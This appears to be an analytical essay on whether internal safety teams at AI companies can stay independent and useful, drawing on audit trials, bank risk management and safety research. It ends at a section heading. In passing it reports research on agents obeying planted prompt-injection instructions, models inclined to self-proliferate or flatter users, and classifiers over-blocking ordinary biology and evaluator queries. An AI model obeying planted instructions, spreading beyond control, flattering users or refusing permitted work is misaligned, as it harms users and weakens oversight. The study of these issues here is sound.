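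About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the rise of less than three percentage points in the share of readings within the limit. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to lose their electricity supply if the regulator learned how much they polluted.

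This second result is less secure than the first. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings are real, because the same plants had polluted heavily before. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people doing the re-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

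The trial introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomly assign it separately. They argue that the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If re-checks were the only change, plants could still look for a lenient auditor.

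### From auditors to employees

Members of a safety team are employees, which in one respect leaves them in a weaker position than the Gujarat auditors, who were outside firms. An audit team in Gujarat could serve up to 15 plants a year and survive losing one as a client, but an employee has a single employer, who controls salary, shares and promotion. If paying the auditor gives a plant this much influence, there is little reason to expect an employer to have less over its safety team.

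But an employer may have better motives than the plants, which wanted a document to satisfy the regulator and had no use for an accurate one. An AI company sometimes needs to know what its model can do, if only to avoid an embarrassing failure. Its managers may want accurate test results in private but prefer a more favorable version for the board or the public.

Safety researchers may also misreport for a different reason than the auditors in Gujarat did. Many of those auditors apparently made up readings, and people who lie on purpose can stop when they no longer gain from it. A safety researcher who has come to share management's outlook believes the favourable report, so a bonus for accuracy might change what they write less. The trial is still evidence against the strongest claim, that auditors can never be independent, because changing the incentives removed most of the false reports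 within two years.

Checking an AI test is harder than checking a chimney reading. In Gujarat, both visits used the same equipment, and the results were compared with a legal limit. A second team can rerun an AI test on the same version of a model, which would expose invented or selectively reported results. But rerunning the test would not show whether it was a good one, because experts often disagree about which tests matter and which scores are dangerous.

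Honest reports reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them. Plants whose readings were less than one and a half times the limit rarely faced severe penalties, and they did not noticeably clean up. An independent safety team would have the same problem if nobody with power over the product cared about its findings. The trial supports changing who selects, pays and checks a team, but does not suggest that this alone will make products safer.

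### Does closeness to management give a team influence?

Some people who work inside companies would say this argument misses how they get things done, because a team that keeps its distance learns less about the product and has no allies when it needs help. The interviews partly support them. Ahlawat and colleagues found that staff learned about new products through personal contacts, and that sympathetic executives gave them money, new colleagues and support in disputes with product leaders. In a crisis, such as a public scandal or a tense election, companies let their ethics staff make changes that the companies had previously resisted. One engineer turned an emergency measure into a lasting project, which would have been much harder for an outsider.

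Closeness can improve the checking. Schuett's article on internal audit cites a study in which good relationships with the people under review contributed to the quality of audits of computer systems. Guénin-Paracini, Malsch and Tremblay (2015) observed and interviewed auditors at work, and found that an audit depends largely on whether the people being audited are willing to cooperate. The auditors worked hard to win this cooperation, but this could make them less willing to act against those people later. Formal rules could not remove the conflict, so auditors had to renegotiate their independence in every job.

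This is a real drawback, but staff may overestimate how much they must concede to stay on good terms. *Auditor-Client Disagreements and Independence* (2014) asked experienced auditors about past disputes with clients' managers. When the auditor conceded nothing, the relationship usually stayed the same or became stronger. But the auditors were relying on memory, and they may prefer to remember the times when firmness worked. They could also point to accounting standards that both sides recognised, and AI testers often lack such standards.

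Which manager the team is close to also matters. A chief executive's support can help testers overrule a product manager, but it does little to help them when the chief executive wants the release. If the team's influence depends on one sympathetic executive, it ends when that person leaves.

A company could test whether closeness gives its safety team influence by looking at its own past decisions. If it does, managers should have delayed or changed some releases because the team asked them to, even though it hurt the business, including when neither the law nor a public scandal forced them to. If the team gets on well with everyone and the company can find no such case, the managers probably have more influence over the team than the team has over them.

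## When does a safety team do more harm than good?

A safety team can do harm even if management has never captured it. It can hold back useful products, spend its effort on the wrong risks, or give everyone else in the company an excuse to stop thinking about safety. Its research can also make models more capable, or make the company look better, without reducing any danger. These criticisms come both from people who want companies to move faster and from people who want them to stop.

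### Delay and false alarms

Schuett accepts that the internal auditors he recommends would add friction. Executives and senior researchers may see the auditors as bureaucratic, and may resist them for fear of what they will uncover. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the assessment methods, and that fixing these and repeating the assessment could have taken weeks or months more.

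Whether a delay is worth it depends on how often the team's alarms are right. Suppose a company plans 100 releases, 5 of which have a serious flaw. The safety team flags 60 per cent of the flawed releases and 10 per cent of the 95 sound ones. On average, that gives 3 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so 76 per cent of the alarms are false. A product manager could correctly complain that about three in four objections were groundless, even though the team is six times as likely to flag a flawed release as a sound one.

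If the company holds every flagged release until engineers have fixed or cleared it, it pays for 12.5 delays and stops 3 flaws:

12.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 4.2

Holding every flagged release is therefore worthwhile only if the harm averted per flawed release is more than about 4.2 times the cost of one delay. If a delay costs $10 million, the average flaw would have to do more than about $42 million of damage. A model that helps criminals break into hospitals could easily do that much, unlike a chatbot that is sometimes rude. The harm has to include damage to people outside the company, and the cost of delay has to include what users lose while they wait.

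The answer also depends on how common serious flaws are. If 1 release in 100 is seriously flawed, the team is worth obeying only if the harm from a flawed release exceeds 17.5 times the cost of a delay. If 20 in 100 are flawed, the harm only has to exceed 1.7 times that cost. A team could therefore be worth obeying when it reviews a much more powerful model but do more harm than good when it reviews routine updates, even if it is equally skilled at both.

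AI companies publish few of the figures needed for this calculation. Some of the best are for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests. When a classifier detects a request about a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and false alarms, so it is not a false-alarm rate.

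The burden on one group of users can also be heavy even when the average is low. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including many ordinary questions about health. In August it narrowed the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the new classifier still catches everything it should, about 85 per cent or more of the earlier alarms were false, a higher share than in the illustration. Even then, the model was unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

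Anthropic argues that without the classifier, it would have had to hold the model back for weeks or months until the safeguards were more precise. That would have delayed access for all users, whereas a false alarm gave one user a somewhat worse answer. A company can tolerate many more false alarms when each does so little harm. OpenAI made a similar choice in February 2026 with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday work, but that OpenAI held back the full access that would let customers automate it at scale. The company also planned to let vetted security professionals use it for more sensitive work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* adds that suspicious traffic goes to a less capable model, and forecasts that this will affect "a very small portion of traffic".

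Blocking prompts can also harm safety. Fable 5's safeguards may have stopped some criminals, but they also made it harder for outsiders to check the product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days.

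Delays to a whole model are easier to measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He called this delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, as RogerDearnaley pointed out in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

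Other critics think such delays are far too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Six weeks is a lot for a company in a race to give up, but it may still be too little time to make the next model much safer.

### Guarding against the wrong risks

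A safety team can assess a minor danger accurately and still miss a major one. This seems to have happened in construction. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety clutter* that the rate of serious injuries and deaths in North American construction has stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety management. The research they review suggests that deaths often come from high-risk activities with missing or inadequate safeguards, and that companies need to manage these separately from minor accidents. But paperwork and overlapping meetings take supervisors' attention away from the few activities most likely to kill someone.

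AI companies may be tempted to focus on whichever risk is convenient to test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could choose a safe model using a single score. They ran up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 through four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks. Three of the tests covered the same 18 models, and their rankings differed greatly.

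Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the safest score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it came second to last on InjecAgent, which measures whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. About two thirds of the valid attacks on it succeeded. GPT-4.1-nano, from OpenAI, had the best result on InjecAgent but was below average on AgentHarm. A company that chose either model for its top score would be exposed to the danger that the other test measures. Llama may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks, since a failed attempt counts as safe. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per test, so small differences in rank mean little, but these are large.

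Another of their results shows how a badly chosen score can encourage false alarms. The test R-Judge asks a model to read records of what agents did and decide which are unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. In this test, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that answers "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, therefore scores

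2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. If managers judged a safety team by such a score, the team could do well by objecting to everything.

A safety team that chooses which risks to guard against also chooses whose risks count. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society said that power can determine how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. An internal team may work hardest on harms to paying customers, or on harms that would embarrass the company, while people who never use the product have nobody to speak for them.

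The best reply is that a company without a safety team also has priorities, but has not written them down where others could criticise them. A team that tests for many dangers can find where its models are weakest and shift its effort accordingly. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to do dangerous things, found consistently worse behaviour in cybersecurity and self-proliferation, where a model spreads beyond its developer's control, than in other areas. This reply is weaker if the existing work has used up the money and attention that the larger danger needed, as Raheemy and colleagues fear has happened on building sites.

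### When everyone else stops thinking about safety

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) make a distinction much like the one between safety activity and safety outcomes. They use "safety work" for audits, training courses, risk forms and anything else whose main purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the prevention of injury.

Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance. It is extremely difficult to demonstrate that work is safe, so organisations offer evidence of their safety work instead, such as a record of 40 review meetings. Rae and Provan do not conclude that organisations should abolish safety work, even where it prevents no injuries. It may help people make sense of an uncertain situation. An organisation that did none also could not convince others that it was doing enough, so it could not carry on its main business.

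*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) gives this argument some support. It draws on six months of monthly interviews with 12 middle-ranking and senior safety professionals and more than 240 hours of field observation. The researchers found no work by these professionals aimed at reducing risks to workers. The professionals often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. But the sample was small, and the researchers sorted tasks into categories from an existing model of safety work, which may have influenced what they saw. Some administrative tasks may also prevent accidents indirectly.

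Raheemy and colleagues describe how safety paperwork might make people less careful. Workers may come to equate safety with completing it and stop asking whether the safeguards suit the job in front of them. The documents then create a false sense of security even where a safeguard is missing. Such tasks tend to accumulate because companies usually add new ones after an accident but rarely have occasion to remove any.

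False reassurance can cancel out the benefit of a competent team. In the illustration above, the team leaves 87.5 of the 100 releases unflagged, and 2 of these are flawed. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 5 per cent to about 2.3 per cent. Suppose that managers are so encouraged by the clean report that they skip a limited trial and give the model to three times as many people. If the harm grows in proportion to the number of users, the expected harm is now higher than if nobody had tested the model:

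3 × 2.3% = 6.9%, compared with 5%

The gain disappears once the company accepts more than about 2.2 times the exposure. Greater exposure could mean more users, more access to customers' computers, or less human supervision.

Two ways of improving the team have very different effects on these results.

| Illustrative team | Share of alarms that are false | Harm per flaw needed to justify holding every flagged release | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Extra exposure that cancels the gain |
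|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 60% of flawed releases and 10% of sound ones | 76% | 4.2 times the cost of a delay | 2.3% | 2.2 times |
| Flags 60% of flawed releases and 2% of sound ones | 39% | 1.6 times | 2.1% | 2.4 times |
| Flags 90% of flawed releases and 10% of sound ones | 68% | 3.1 times | 0.6% | 8.6 times |

Reducing false alarms makes a safety team's decisions much easier to follow but hardly makes its approval more trustworthy. For that, the team has to miss fewer flaws. Product managers who complain about delays will press for fewer false alarms, and they notice every one. Nobody notices a missed flaw until it causes harm, so a team that responds to complaints may neglect to reduce the number it misses.

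Supporters can reply that, under the Three Lines Model, the builders remain responsible for a product's risks after the safety team approves it. A company can also make a rule that a clean report does not by itself justify wider access or weaker monitoring. But neither measure can fully control how people behave. At the National Academies workshop, David Bates of Harvard worried that people will watch AI systems less closely as the systems become more accurate. Bates was talking about medicine, but engineers might become less careful in the same way if their safety team is usually right.

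The evidence for this charge is weaker than its popularity suggests. Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge that research has not yet shown that useless safety work directly causes serious injuries. Their study classified such work using three focus groups and visits to 11 building sites, but did not measure its effect on accidents. They also warn that companies may cut safety work too broadly and remove something that protects people. Much of what they call clutter is useful in principle but badly designed or delivered, such as a warning that workers cannot access when they need it. Companies should redesign those tasks and eliminate only work that is inherently of little value.

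### Research that makes models more capable

Safety researchers at AI companies develop new methods, and critics say some of these mainly improve products. A model that interprets instructions more accurately is less likely to cause an accident, but it is also more useful to customers and criminals. If the company's other researchers would have taken longer to find the method, the safety team may have sped up the development of more dangerous models.

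In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested a related claim, that progress on "safety" tests often just reflects more capable models. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 unrelated ones. Two ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68.

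| Test | What a higher score meant | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better at recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Repeats fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers closer to what people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers more graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discriminates less between groups in decisions | 0.33 |
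| Sycophancy | Less likely to repeat the user's own opinion | −0.67 |

A company could raise its score on the first four measures in the table by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues call presenting such improvements as safety progress "safetywashing". For example, they criticised Google DeepMind for using part of a bias test as a safety measure even though its correlation with capability was 0.77. The last line of the table shows that more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, which is also evidence against the idea that capable models will become safe automatically.

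GPQA is on the list because its creators hoped it would help research on scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues concluded that many methods in this field were repackaged ways of making models better at answering questions. Two years later, Wang and colleagues used GPQA as one of their two measures of a model's general knowledge, which fits that criticism.

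Later tests give a more mixed picture. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety, measured by their dangerous inclinations, and their general quality, measured by popularity on a public ranking. Wang and colleagues found that the result can depend on the scoring formula. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16. They also found a correlation of 0.72, after adjusting for general knowledge, between AgentHarm scores and a separate test of whether users could trick a model into giving harmful answers. Both tests therefore seem to capture a tendency to go along with harmful requests, though the estimate comes from 19 models and is imprecise.

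A score can mislead even when it is unrelated to capability. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), but only because their companies' filters blocked the prompts before the models could answer. The filters give real protection while they are in place, but the scores don't show how the models would behave without them.

None of these correlations shows that a safety team accelerated AI, because a test can track capability even if the research behind it made no model more capable. Defenders of scalable oversight also have a serious argument, which Ren and colleagues list but consider unreliable without measurements. If an AI system writes code that no human fully understands, people will need some way to check it for hidden sabotage, and any such method will probably require capable models. A fairer test of a new method would compare two equally capable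 models, only one of which was trained with it. If the model trained with the method hides fewer errors or helps fewer attackers, the method has reduced danger in a way that capability alone would not. The company would still have to ask whether the method also helped it build the next, more dangerous model sooner.

### Safety as a symbol

The remaining accusation is that a safety team exists to make its company look responsible. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this can happen in her work on American employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures, because they showed outsiders that the employer took the law seriously, whether or not they changed who got hired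 and promoted. Judges gradually came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, often without examining how well they worked, so employers helped to decide what the law meant.

AI companies have similar reasons to set up visible safety teams, since officials and customers can check that a team exists much more easily than they can check its work. Schuett presents a better reputation as a reason for AI companies to appoint internal auditors, and expects the first company to do so to get most of the favourable publicity. He also mentions a concern from research on outside auditors that being seen to be audited may matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than the substance of the audit.

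A safety team that a company creates for show may still become useful. Edelman recognised that equal-opportunity offices could strengthen the position of employees who believed in the offices' official purpose. Similarly, an AI company may hire well-known safety researchers to impress the public, but those researchers may take the job seriously, know what the models can do, and embarrass the company if they resign in protest.

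## Did banks with stronger risk departments take less risk?

Critics have also accused banks of hiring risk managers merely to satisfy regulators. This is easier to check in banking than in most industries, because large American banks publish reports on how they organise risk management and their share prices reflect bad news daily. Banks that gave their risk departments more standing lost less in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, but it is much harder to show that the departments were the reason.

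### Scoring 72 banks

Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), studied 72 American bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. Together these held 78 per cent of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they gave each bank a score called the Risk Management Index, based on six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer or someone with equivalent duties
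- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's.

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, gave the most weight to the facts that tended to vary together. Scores just before the crisis ranged from 0.14 at Corus Bankshares to 1.27 at Wells Fargo.

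The index measures a department's standing and is weak evidence of the quality of its work. A bank could score well with a highly paid risk officer whom its traders ignored. Some of the pay figures are also estimates, because companies only have to disclose what their five best-paid executives earn, and the risk officer was in that group in only about a fifth of cases. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest salary. They argue that this probably overstates the pay of weak risk officers, which would make a real benefit harder to detect.

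In 2006, 96 per cent of the banks had a chief risk officer, so having one cannot explain which banks did well in the crisis. But the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 30 per cent of the banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured risk using tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. The average tail risk in the study was 0.047, meaning that a bank's shares fell by an average of 4.7 per cent on those days.

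Tail risk measures losses to shareholders. It includes harm to customers, other banks or taxpayers only if investors expect the bank to pay for it, so the results provide little evidence about harms that a company can leave others to bear. Wells Fargo, for example, had the highest score of all before the crisis, yet American regulators fined it in 2016 because its staff had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission.

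### Smaller losses on the worst days

Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 did better in 2007 and 2008 than lower-scoring banks of similar size, capital and loan quality. A score one standard deviation (about 0.28 points) higher went with about 11 per cent lower tail risk. On an average bad day, the bank's shares fell by roughly 0.8 percentage points less. Its annual share return was about 9 percentage points higher, and its bad loans were lower by about half a per cent of assets.

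Citigroup scored 0.48 before the crisis, far below Wells Fargo. By this estimate, if the two banks had been otherwise alike, Citigroup's shares would have fallen about 2.3 percentage points more than Wells Fargo's on an average bad day.

The link was weaker over the full period from 1995 to 2010. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher had, on average, 5.4 per cent lower tail risk the following year. The difference was 13.2 per cent when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself in other years.

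This link is barely visible in the raw figures, where the correlation between a bank's score and its tail risk the next year was only −0.03. Large banks tended to have both stronger risk departments and riskier shares, which hid any benefit. Adjusting for size is reasonable, but the result depends on doing it well.

Outside the crisis years, banks with higher scores earned somewhat more on their assets than other banks, but their shares did no better. A chief executive who cared mainly about the share price would therefore have had little reason to strengthen the risk department before the crisis.

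It is also unclear what the stronger departments did to protect their banks. In an early draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with high scores held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. In the published article, the link with mortgage securities was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the biggest banks' especially large holdings, and they found no significant link with derivatives trading.

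The estimated benefit was also smaller in the published article. Raising a bank's score by one standard deviation lowered its tail risk by about 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.62 in the draft. The figures are not directly comparable, because the draft covered fewer years and measured tail risk on the stock market's worst days instead of the bank's own.

### Did the risk department cause the difference?

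A cautious bank may choose both safe investments and a powerful risk officer. Its risk department would then look effective even if it changed nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. Banks whose shares did worst in 1998, the year of Russia's financial crisis, had weaker risk departments over the following decade than other banks of similar size, and did not strengthen them any faster. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk lasts, perhaps even after a serious scare.

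The bias could also run the other way. A bank that plans to take large risks has good reason to hire a strong risk officer, just as a chemical plant needs more safety staff than an office. Banks with less capital and more derivatives trading did tend to have higher scores. A simple comparison could therefore hide the benefit of a risk department.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried several ways to separate the department's effect from the bank's character. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much less a bank's shares fell on an average bad day if its score was one standard deviation higher.

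| Comparison | Smaller fall on an average bad day | Chance of so strong a result if there were no link |
|---|---|---|
| Different banks, 1995–2010 | 0.25 percentage points | Under 5% |
| Each bank with itself in other years | 0.6 points | Under 5% |
| Scores predicted from similar banks, 2001–2010 | 0.6 points | Under 10% |
| Different banks, crisis years only | 0.8 points | Under 1% |
| Scores predicted from similar banks, crisis years only | 1.4 points | Under 10% |
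| Scores predicted from each bank's own history | 2.7 points | Under 1% |

Comparing a bank with itself over time, a method called fixed effects, rules out any explanation that stays constant. If Wells Fargo had always been equally cautious, its caution could not explain why its tail risk was lower in some years than in others. But the method doesn't account for changes in a bank's attitude toward risk. A new chief executive might sell risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year, and it would look as if the promotion had reduced the bank's risk.

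To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the risk department but should not affect the bank's risk in any other way. American banks generally strengthened their risk departments between 1998 and 2000, after the Russian crisis and a law that let them enter new businesses. For each bank, Ellul and Yerramilli calculated how much other banks of similar size had improved, and used this to predict the bank's own score in later years. A change in one bank's attitude to risk is unlikely to have caused all its peers to improve.

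This works only if the peers' improvement had no other connection with the bank's later risk. But banks of similar size may have entered the same new businesses or faced the same pressure from supervisors, and either could have changed their risk directly. The results point in the expected direction, but they are also too imprecise to rule out, at the usual 5 per cent level, that the department had no effect.

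The largest estimate in the table is more than ten times the smallest, so the study is much better evidence that a benefit exists than of its size. Ellul and Yerramilli think strong risk departments do restrain risk, but that banks' changing attitudes to risk also account for part of the pattern, and that the two effects are very hard to separate.

They also could not determine which parts of the index mattered. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with having an experienced and active board committee. Higher profits were associated mainly with having a well-paid risk officer. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure on its own was clearly linked to tail risk.

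### Pay and reporting lines

Before the crisis, many American lenders sold their mortgages to investors soon after making them, so they had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay. *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) found that stronger risk departments partly offset this problem. According to Ellul and Yerramilli's description of the result, fewer borrowers defaulted when the lender's risk manager received a larger share of the total pay of its five best-paid executives.

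Defaults are a better test of a risk department's work than share prices, because checking loans is part of the job. But lenders chose how much to pay their risk managers, so lenders that were already careful may have paid them more. Keys and colleagues also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. They suggest that lightly regulated lenders may have been more careful because their own funding was fragile.

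In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) used American banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 to test whether it mattered who the chief risk officer reported to. Among 372 banks, those with a chief risk officer on the executive board did no better than the others. The study also had data on reporting lines for 85 mostly larger banks. Compared with banks where the risk officer reported to neither the board nor the chief executive, returns were 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board and 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive, after adjusting for other differences.

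These differences are suspiciously large, since the average bank in the group lost only 26 per cent. Only seven banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have produced much of the result. Aebi and colleagues also had no instrumental variable, and a board that insists on hearing from the risk officer may be more careful in other ways. The result fits the case for giving a safety team direct access to the board, but thirteen banks are weak evidence for it.

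Their findings suggest that simply having a dedicated risk committee is not enough. Banks with one did worse than banks without one unless the committee met often. In one of their main estimates, it had to meet more than about six times a year for the bank to do as well as one with no committee. Few banks had such a committee, so the exact number is unreliable.

The two research teams disagree about directors with a background in finance. Ellul and Yerramilli count them as a strength if they sit on the risk committee. Aebi and colleagues looked at the whole board and, in some comparisons, found that banks with more of these directors had lower returns in the crisis. A director who understands complicated investments can spot bad ones, but may also be more willing to approve risky ones.

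Later research casts more doubt on risk committees. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting one up did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be useful because it is meant to keep the bank at the level of risk the board wants, which may be high. Ellul, in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), similarly distinguishes the people who choose how much risk a bank should take from the people who measure and monitor it. A risk department can therefore do its job well at a bank whose board has chosen to take a lot of risk.

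### Why a veto may not be enough

In *Financial Risk Management* (2009), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar used a mathematical model to work out when an independent risk manager fails. In the model, a trader chooses between two investments that are equally good on average, but one can gain or lose more. The trader receives a bonus if the investment succeeds and pays nothing if it fails, so the riskier one is tempting. The trader and the risk manager both see evidence about which investment is likely to succeed. The risk manager then approves or blocks the trader's choice, depending on whether its expected reward is worth the capital it would tie up.

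Suppose the evidence favours the safer investment and is right 70 per cent of the time. A risk manager who earns the same whichever investment succeeds might approve the safer one 70 per cent of the time and the riskier one 30 per cent of the time. If the trader's bonus for the safer one is $100,000, the trader can expect

0.7 × 0.7 × $100,000 = $49,000

from following the evidence. The riskier investment has a 30 per cent chance of approval and a 30 per cent chance of success. It is therefore more attractive to the trader only if its bonus exceeds

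$49,000 ÷ (0.3 × 0.3) ≈ $544,000

With no risk manager, a bonus of about $233,000 would be enough to make the trader ignore the evidence. Adding a risk manager more than doubles the bonus needed, but a large enough bonus would still make the trader ignore it.

The risk manager's own pay also affects how well the trader is restrained. If the risk manager earned twice as much when the riskier investment succeeded, the chance of approval would rise to 60 per cent, and a bonus of about $272,000 would tempt the trader. Poor evidence also makes the risk manager less effective. If the evidence were right only 60 per cent of the time, a risk manager with flat pay would no longer restrain a trader offered a bonus of $225,000.

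Landier and colleagues also show that a trader who stands to gain enough can win over the risk manager, for example by offering a better-paid career on the trading floor. They point to the French bank Société Générale, where the trader Jérôme Kerviel lost about €5 billion on unauthorised bets. The bank's own inquiry mentioned collusion by an employee who handled his trades.

One remedy is to charge traders more for capital when they bet against the evidence. In the model, a high enough charge always makes them follow the evidence. But the Swiss bank UBS let its businesses borrow at the bank's own low cost, however risky they were. A charge based on market prices also fails when those prices understate the danger, as they did before the crisis.

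The model contains no data, so it cannot show how often any of this happens, but it explains why a risk department that was effective for years might stop being effective even if its staff and powers stayed the same. At an AI company, the rewards for releasing AI systems may grow as the systems become more capable, and a safety team with unchanged authority would then restrain its colleagues less.

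Competition can make this worse. In *Risk Management Failures*, Bouvard and Lee (2016) model financial firms racing for the same trades, where a firm that takes time to check risks may lose the deal. When some firms stop checking, the others face more time pressure and may stop too. Each firm's decision makes sense on its own, but they would all be better off if everyone kept checking. A stronger risk department at one firm might only lose it business, which is why Bouvard and Lee see a case for regulation.

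### HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to alert senior managers to the danger of lending to borrowers with poor credit or too little paperwork. He failed to restrain those managers, and Ellul and Yerramilli cite him as an example of a risk manager without real power.

The British bank HBOS dismissed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, in 2004 and needed a rescue in 2008. Moore later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the bank that it was growing too fast and that its sales culture was dangerous. HBOS said it had removed his post in a reorganisation, and an investigation by its auditor, KPMG, rejected his claims.

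The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards nevertheless found in *An accident waiting to happen* (2013) that the risk department had lower status than the divisions it was supposed to check. The executives who ran it lacked experience in risk management and knew that their best hopes of promotion were in other parts of the bank. This resembles the career incentive that Landier and colleagues describe, and it needs no secret deal, because everyone could see which jobs led to promotion.

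Moore's dismissal alone does not explain the collapse. His warnings mostly concerned how HBOS sold products to ordinary customers, while its largest losses came from lending to companies, much of it for commercial property. Keeping him might not have prevented those loans. But colleagues who saw him dismissed had less reason to raise concerns about other parts of the bank.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its own supervision of the bank. During that time, rising interest rates sharply reduced the value of the long-term bonds the bank owned. It had bought most of those bonds before the previous risk officer stepped down, so the vacancy can't explain those purchases.

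Silicon Valley Bank's models showed that rising interest rates could hurt it badly and that it was breaching its internal limits. Managers responded by changing the models' assumptions, which lowered the measured risk, but the bank kept the same bonds. A new chief risk officer started only a few months before customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.

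## What do Boeing, NASA and the US Navy's submarines show?

Aircraft, spacecraft and submarines fail too rarely for the statistical comparisons possible with banks, but official investigators have described some of the failures in great detail. Boeing, NASA and the US Navy also put their safety staff in very different positions.

| | Boeing's delegated unit | NASA's shuttle safety staff, up to 2003 | The Navy's submarine safety programme |
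|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The manufacturer | The agency that flew the shuttle | The Navy, which buys and operates the submarines |
| Who controls their pay or budget | Boeing managers | Largely the shuttle programme | Superiors outside the submarine projects |
| What they can block | A design approval or an aircraft's certificate | Very little in practice | Certification to dive to full depth |

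### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

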